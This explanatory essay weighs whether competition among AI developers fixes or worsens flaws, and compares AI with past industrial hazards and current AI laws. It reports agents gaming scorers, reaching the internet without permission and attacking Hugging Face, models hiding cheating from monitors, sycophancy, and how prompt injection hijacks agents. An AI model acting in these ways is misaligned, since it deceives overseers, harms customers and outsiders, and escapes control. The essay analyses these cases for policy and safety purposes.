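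Customers also punish only the cheating they notice. Asking the model is little help, since most of the five that AISI tested would not admit to cheating (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Customers will eventually notice a broken program, but they may never notice an invented figure in a market report. A customer who never finds out is as satisfied as one who got honest work, like Akerlof's car buyers before the gearbox fails.

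The wide gap in cheating rates between developers also fits this view. Models with rates above 50 per cent remain on the market, though they would struggle to find buyers if customers reliably abandoned developers whose agents cheat. These models may be cheaper or better at other things, and the tests encourage cheating more than ordinary work does. Customers may also have had little information about cheating. Gray Swan launched its tracker only in December 2026, and most public safety data on AI models comes from their developers, InternetUA notes.

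### Anthropic's repairs in 2026

The best evidence on how a developer handles these pressures is an account Anthropic published on 31 August 2026. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive caveats, because doing so earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

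Three days is a small loss. A year earlier, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had noticed the tendency to cheat only late in training, when going back would have meant losing much more. Better monitoring kept the loss small enough that the repair was an easy decision.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than ever. Software checked all of them, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and new faults arrived faster than staff could remove them. As an invented example, if 1,000 environments arrive each month and staff can clear 800, 1,000 will be uncleared after five months. If the company uses them anyway and a tenth are faulty, about 100 may be teaching the model to cheat. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which can teach it to hide what it is doing.

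In April Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and asked each environment's creators to test it. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use, and returned them to use only after they were repaired and recertified. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

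This record contains some evidence for both views. Anthropic does not blame competition for the backlog, but competition rewards speed, and a company that made environments only as fast as it could check them would not have had a backlog. But Anthropic began the freeze about three months before it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, so it was not responding to a public scandal over those break-ins. The owners of Texas power plants did much less after 2011, despite far better evidence of harm. However, the freeze applied only to changes in the environments, so it was a smaller sacrifice than a month without training.

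The repair was also incomplete. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This looks a little like the normalization of deviance at NASA, though the reviewers may have been short of time, or have seen so many false alarms that they stopped trusting the software. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which would help in either case.

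### What OpenAI patched and what it missed

OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but the investigation into the Hugging Face incident found cheating in earlier training that the company had missed at the time, including the copied library. Patching an environment prevents models from learning the same hack there again, but it does not remove what a model has already learned, which is why Anthropic went back to an earlier version in February.

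OpenAI was also slow to act on what its staff did see. It writes that in late May 2026 an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They closed some security holes and let the tests resume, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI began to shut the activity down about eight weeks after the first sighting. The company attributes the delay to weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings. Haste may also have played a part, but OpenAI's account gives no direct evidence of it.

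OpenAI moved quickly after the attack. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, for two weeks according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It said it had "incurred great cost", and experts consulted by Fortune put the computing bill for the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards by expanding its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that give credit for recognising a broken task and stopping. This comes closer to repairing the whole class of flaws than patching one loophole would, though the graders are themselves proxies for the behaviour OpenAI wants.

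### What outsiders could check

Both companies are describing their own conduct. They admit to some embarrassing things, which makes their accounts more believable, but each also has a strong interest in appearing to have the problem under control.

Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the dates they examined. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned repairs, so it can't confirm that OpenAI has patched most of the reward hacks it knew about.

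OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's answers, but even from this limited review, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the reviewers told Fortune the agents had discovered how to produce an answer for any task within hours of finding one another. The agents then spent nearly all their effort on making the scorer accept the answers as legitimately earned. A company that tried to prevent a repeat only by hiding the answers better would therefore have missed the main problem.

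*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. Readers would need the employees' reasoning to tell whether commercial pressure kept anyone from acting on the signs in May. After the Challenger disaster, investigators could question managers about their reasoning under oath.

Anthropic's case shows that just preparing for an outside review can help. The company had searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a batch of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, SecurityWeek reported. METR's published work on Anthropic is less thorough than this suggests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes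 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The account of the training environments therefore still rests mostly on Anthropic's word.

### Sycophancy, a flaw that users can like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. It praised foolish business plans and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

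*OpenAI's Latest Tech Report* attributes the sycophancy to a change in the rewards used in training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

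Businesses naturally measure user approval, and in this case it rewarded the flaw. The flattery was so extreme that customers mocked it in public, which helped to correct it. Milder flattery is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In its experiments, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who removed this milder sycophancy might therefore lose customers.

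OpenAI's experience with the next model supports this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent in a test designed to provoke them. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested at losing the warmer model that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of those users missed the model's style rather than its flattery, but the two are hard to separate.

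Sycophancy was still present in November 2026, when Gray Swan measured a rate of 17.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan's test differs from OpenAI's, so the figures can't show whether the industry has improved since 2025.

### Prompt injection, a flaw that costs something to remove

An AI agent that handles email or browses the web reads a lot of text written by strangers. If a stranger hides instructions in a page or document, the agent may follow them as though they came from its user and, for example, send private files to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command.

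Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection completely. It advised companies to limit the damage a deceived agent could do. OpenAI took a similar view that December, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

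Companies have still sold agents widely. A review of 100 agents in commercial use found that only 11 per cent withstood a single hostile document, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four to the same underlying flaw.

The models themselves have become much harder to fool. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, recounts that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had scored 99.99 per cent for resisting instructions injected directly and 97.13 per cent for those hidden in outside material. But if the second score means that 2.87 per cent of attacks succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 24 times has about an even chance of getting through at least once (1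 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50). Attackers can automate their attempts, and an agent that reads thousands of web pages gives them many chances.

Stronger protection exists, but it makes agents less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other processes the untrusted text but can't take any action, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data is allowed to go. In one benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), a newer version for teams of agents stopped every attack in one benchmark, but in another it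 completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a version that protected each agent separately.

A customer comparing two agents will notice at once that one completes fewer tasks, but may never learn that the same agent would have resisted an attack. Competition therefore pushes makers towards protections that barely reduce an agent's usefulness, such as further training of the model, and away from designs that restrict what the agent can do.

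Of these three flaws, competition seems to work best against specification gaming in software, because customers want it fixed and can often tell when it hasn't been. Some customers prefer mild sycophancy, and fixing prompt injection would require customers to give up something visible for a benefit they mostly can't see.

### The pacing debate

Some people inside the industry think competition is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and the company said in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to slow down together.

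OpenAI's August pause was a practical example of pacing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. The article also reported that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and that nothing guaranteed that either company would keep taking enough time.

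In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

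The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of the future that nobody can check, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. Six weeks of security work may still make Anthropic's next model safer, regardless of the effect on the industry's timetable.

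A delay that bound every leading developer would do more, and Amodei's essay also proposed laws to that effect, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping rules to benefit themselves. This suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford assessments and outside testing more easily than small ones, and a company near the front gains if the law slows down those behind it. Capture is harder to argue for the compulsory wait, which would also hold back whichever company has the best model, and that may well be Anthropic.

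The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support suggests that they too see the race as an obstacle, though endorsing a slowdown that would apply to everyone puts them at little disadvantage. Anthropic's own delay is more convincing because it puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage. If a rival releases a clearly better model before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting while customers leave.

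## Which measures shortened past delays, and would they work for AI?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, as Anthropic is risking with its six-week delay. Most measures that shortened past delays avoided this problem because they applied to a whole industry or changed the cost of waiting. Whether these measures would work for AI depends on how much specification gaming resembles the dangers they were designed for.

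| Danger | Fixed deadline? | Known repair? | Who bears the harm? | How many must act? | Does it adapt? | Is the harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes | Owners of the software and their customers | Every organisation with affected software | No | Mostly |
| Memory errors | No | Yes, for new code | Mostly customers | Thousands of software makers | Attackers do | Partly |
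| Antibiotic resistance | No | No, only ways to slow it | Mostly patients | Doctors, farmers and governments everywhere | Yes | Rarely |
| Grid failure in a freeze | No | Yes | Mostly customers | Owners of power plants and gas wells in one region | No | Power returns, but people die |
| Ozone loss | No | Yes, once substitutes existed | Everyone | A few chemical companies and nearly every government | No | Yes, over decades |
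| Specification gaming | No | Only for single loopholes | Developers, customers and outsiders | A few leading developers, for now | Yes, during training | Mostly, so far |

### The row for specification gaming

AI developers have no binding deadline for repairing a fault. When they are hurrying to meet a launch date for a new model, they have a reason to leave the fault for the next version.

Developers can close individual loopholes, but they can't fix the whole class except in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check whether the real goal was met.

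The harm is less one-sided than it was with asbestos, because cheating wastes the developer's training as well as the customer's money. But developers have much less reason to count losses to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which was not part of OpenAI's test.

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, much as a few companies once made nearly all the world's CFCs. This is the most encouraging part of the comparison, but it may not last. Other companies publish models that anyone can download and train further, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

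A model punished for cheating may adapt by learning to evade the monitor. But a model changes only when somebody trains it, whereas bacteria evolve on their own. A developer can also restore a saved version of a model, as Anthropic did in February, which a hospital can't do with its bacteria.

Most of the known harm has been limited, though nobody can take back private data an agent has copied. Barkett and colleagues worry that a large enough AI failure could do permanent damage and leave too little evidence for anyone to learn from it.

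### Binding standards

In the early nineteenth century, boilers on American steamboats often exploded. Congress required inspections in 1838 but did not specify what inspectors should look for, and the explosions continued. A second law, in 1852, set a maximum pressure and required inspectors to test boilers above that pressure and engineers to hold licences. The historian John Burke found that deaths in steamboat accidents of all kinds fell by about a third over the next eight years. Other improvements may have helped, but the contrast with the 1838 law suggests that the specific requirements mattered.

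Companies in the steamboat, meatpacking, mining and early aviation industries competed by neglecting safety, according to Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of that neglect.

A standard like the one for boilers needs something an inspector can measure. Regulators could count tonnes of CFCs or set the lowest outdoor temperature at which a power plant had to keep running. AI has no good equivalent measure yet. A law could set a maximum cheating rate, but the rate depends heavily on the test. Developers would also train their models to pass the test the law named, so the legal standard would become another proxy for not cheating.

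Rules about how developers train models would be easier to check. A law could require developers to test every training environment for loopholes before using it and to keep the results for inspectors. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in spring 2026. An inspector could tell whether a developer had done the tests, though the rule wouldn't guarantee an honest model.

### Legal protection for sharing information

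Nobody has measured how much the 1998 US disclosure act helped with Y2K, but it suited the problem because one company's test results were useful to everyone with the same equipment.

AI developers are only partly in that position. They train different models, but their training tasks can have similar loopholes, such as an answer left in a file that the agent can open, so a list of the loopholes one developer found would help its rivals. But details of training are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and protection from lawsuits doesn't stop a rival from using them.

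California, New York and Illinois exempt AI incident reports from public records requests. The exemption protects secrets but also keeps the details from other developers. Each state will publish a yearly summary that combines all the incidents it has reviewed and omits names. A developer might learn from a summary how many incidents occurred but not how to prevent another.

### Liability and insurance

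Some of the best evidence that making companies pay for harm can prevent it comes from workers' compensation. American states began to adopt it widely in the 1910s, and insurers charge many employers more if their staff have more accidents. In 1989 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that the rate of deaths at work would be over 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation.

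Insurance works best when accidents are common enough for insurers to price and everyone can tell who should pay. Diseases that take decades to appear are much harder to insure. The insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers protected themselves but did nothing to reduce the dust.

Work that an AI fakes for business customers might meet both conditions. A customer can count the failures it discovers, and a contract can make the developer pay for them. Insurers can't yet reliably price break-ins by AI agents, because there have been few and each new model may behave differently. The worst losses could also exceed what a company could pay. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to identify every risk in advance, but they accept that the cause of a harm is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products.

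New York's AI law gives victims no new right to sue, although they can still use other laws. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Under the rule for postponing a repair, fines this small would seldom justify an expensive repair.

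### Payment for restraint

England's fixed-fee subscriptions for antibiotics are too recent to show whether they lead to new drugs. The ozone treaty provides better evidence. From 1991, rich countries paid into a fund that helped factories in developing countries stop making and using CFCs. China and India had made such help a condition of joining the treaty. The fund has spent several billion dollars, and developing countries largely met the treaty's 2010 deadline.

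Another payment scheme went wrong because it rewarded a proxy for lower emissions. In the 2000s, some factories that made a refrigerant could earn carbon credits for each tonne they destroyed of HFC-23, a waste gas that strongly warms the climate. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced extra gas in order to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

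Paying someone to hold back works only if the buyer can afford it and can check what the seller would have done otherwise. A pause in AI development meets neither condition, because leading developers could demand enormous sums for waiting and outsiders would struggle to tell whether research had stopped.

Smaller payments are more promising. For example, customers could pay for an honest report that a task is impossible, not only for finished work. OpenAI's newer graders apply the same idea in training.

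### Independent accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways and other transport. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975 so that it could criticise the agencies that write the rules. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or issue regulations. The law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages, to keep its work separate from lawsuits. The board publishes its findings, and the transport department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. By its own count, the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and the organisations that received them have adopted over 80 per cent.

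Accident investigators helped to reduce the danger from wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Between 1964 and 1985, wind shear caused or contributed to 26 major airliner accidents in the United States that killed 620 people. After a crash at Dallas in 1985, the National Transportation Safety Board called for better training and detection. Airlines fitted warning equipment and airports got better radar, and such accidents have been rare since the mid-1990s. NASA's research and the Federal Aviation Administration's rules were also essential to this decline.

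The board had much less success with railways. In 1970, after two trains collided head-on in Connecticut, it recommended systems that automatically stop a train when the driver misses a signal. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020. By then, more than 300 people had died in accidents that the board judged these systems could have prevented. Independent investigation had identified the solution, but for decades nobody forced the railways to pay for it.

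Some of the evidence from an AI incident can be better than the wreckage of a plane, because a developer can keep detailed records of what a model did and run it again in the same situation. But the records may not explain why the model acted as it did, since its written reasoning doesn't always mention cheating. Outside investigators' lack of access is a bigger obstacle. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's permission and saw only records from the dates it chose. Barkett and colleagues recommend following the example of the NTSB, with funding from outside the industry and access that doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation.

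### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and has used them to issue many safety alerts.

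It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft and training improved at the same time. Most reports are voluntary, so they can't measure how often a mistake occurs. Reports only help if somebody acts on them, which the aviation agency failed to do before the 2025 collision in Washington.

AI developers have plenty of near misses to report. When OpenAI's staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, a confidential report might have prompted a faster response, or at least helped other developers know what to look for.

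*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine examples from safety-critical industries. The choices it considers include whether a regulator should run the system, whether to include near misses, and which reports to make compulsory. Trust in NASA was crucial to incident reporting in aviation. A government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute might play the same role for AI, since it has technical staff and is not a regulator.

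Protecting people who report problems would be harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot usually reports a personal mistake, while an AI researcher may be reporting a problem with their employer's most important product. Waiving a fine wouldn't protect a researcher who fears being fired. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees monthly updates on their reports. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

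### What current AI laws require

The three state laws are very similar. They cover "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has its own category for the most capable models, which it calls models "with systemic risk".

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Power to demand a repair |
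|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None required | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | None, but the auditor can recommend changes |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model | Yes, for systemic risks |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Like Texas's 2011 law on power plants, it sets no minimum level of protection, but it is somewhat stronger than the Texas law because developers have to follow the framework they publish. However, they can loosen the framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

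In all three states, developers must report only very serious incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Deception by a model also counts if it was meant to defeat the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, would have to meet this last test, and the developer would judge first whether it did.

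Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the law that also covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. That came close to compulsory near-miss reporting. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's narrower definition instead.

Illinois added the audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, describes any important departures from the law's requirements and recommends improvements. The developer then publishes the report with secrets removed. Developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that Ross Anderson criticised in security certification. Illinois reduces this conflict of interest by banning payments that depend on the result and other financial ties between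 the two, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. California's final law left out yearly audits, which lawmakers had considered starting in 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly.

None of these state laws requires a developer to repair a known flaw. A company could describe specification gaming accurately, report qualifying incidents and still leave the flaw in place if its own framework allowed this. New York's original bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped that rule.

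The EU comes closer to requiring repairs. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model with the help of independent experts and ask for its source code. If an evaluation raises serious, well-supported concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request measures that reduce it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

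These powers would probably not cover an agent that fakes results for individual customers, because a systemic risk has to be large enough to matter across the EU. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The EU also has a code of practice, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They have to identify the root cause, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that they have to take corrective action. This process is the nearest current equivalent of an NTSB investigation, except that the company investigates its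 own incident.

### Is there time to learn from accidents?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a new technology is cheap to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and Barkett and colleagues think AI developers face it.

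Asbestos fits the dilemma well. In 1898, when the industry was small, the evidence of harm was weak. By 1964 the evidence was strong, but builders had already put asbestos in walls and ceilings across the country. Frozen pipes fit the dilemma badly, because plant owners who postponed the repair already knew what could happen. Specification gaming fits it partly. By 2016 researchers knew that trained agents exploit faulty scores, and hardly any business depended on such agents. But nobody could say how the flaw would appear in systems that write software and use the internet.

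Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies that people could still correct easily after discovering a mistake. For AI, his advice would favour saving versions of models and releasing new ones in stages, with new evidence of safety required at each stage. It would also favour caution about publishing model weights, since nobody can recall them.

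Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect AI to spread slowly. Electricity took nearly forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Where mistakes are costly, they expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before relying on AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They apply the same reasoning to the boat that never finished its race, and argue that agents trained that way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

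They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its licence and closed. But they admit that social media went differently, because a product's harm was hard to prove and regulators were slow to act. Many effects of specification gaming are probably closer to those of social media, since customers often don't notice the cheating.

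The adoption figures from 2024 are also too old to be good evidence about today's agents. Slow adoption offers little protection against a model that does harm before anyone adopts it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were still in testing, and no organisation had decided to trust them with access to Hugging Face's systems. However, the damage was limited, and OpenAI then paused training and began to change its methods, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

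The time investigations take is a good argument for the view that AI is moving too fast. The NTSB usually needs one to two years to investigate a major accident. Leading AI developers release several models in that time, so if an AI investigation took as long, the developer could argue that its current model was different. Asbestos manufacturers similarly argued for decades that their factories had become cleaner. An investigation would still be useful if it found faults in how a company checked its training tasks, because those faults can carry over from one model to the next.

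A developer's lead over its rivals may also be too short for careful work. Soviet spies penetrated the secret project that built the first atomic bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied that project's secrecy and concluded that even very strict security would not keep rival AI teams far behind. A developer that left its safety work until just before building a very powerful system would have little time to do it.

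Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are limited, since a bomb has one purpose and AI has thousands. After reviewing 43 works that make the comparison, Hatz argues that it can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also valuable. The same is true of comparisons with boiler standards, which worked because inspectors could measure pressure.

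Both sides support some of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, and think all three would help however AI develops. Barkett and colleagues want anonymous near-miss reports and stronger protection for people who raise concerns. The two sides disagree more sharply about limiting who may build powerful AI. Supporters of licences argue that a government can supervise a few developers more easily than many. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.
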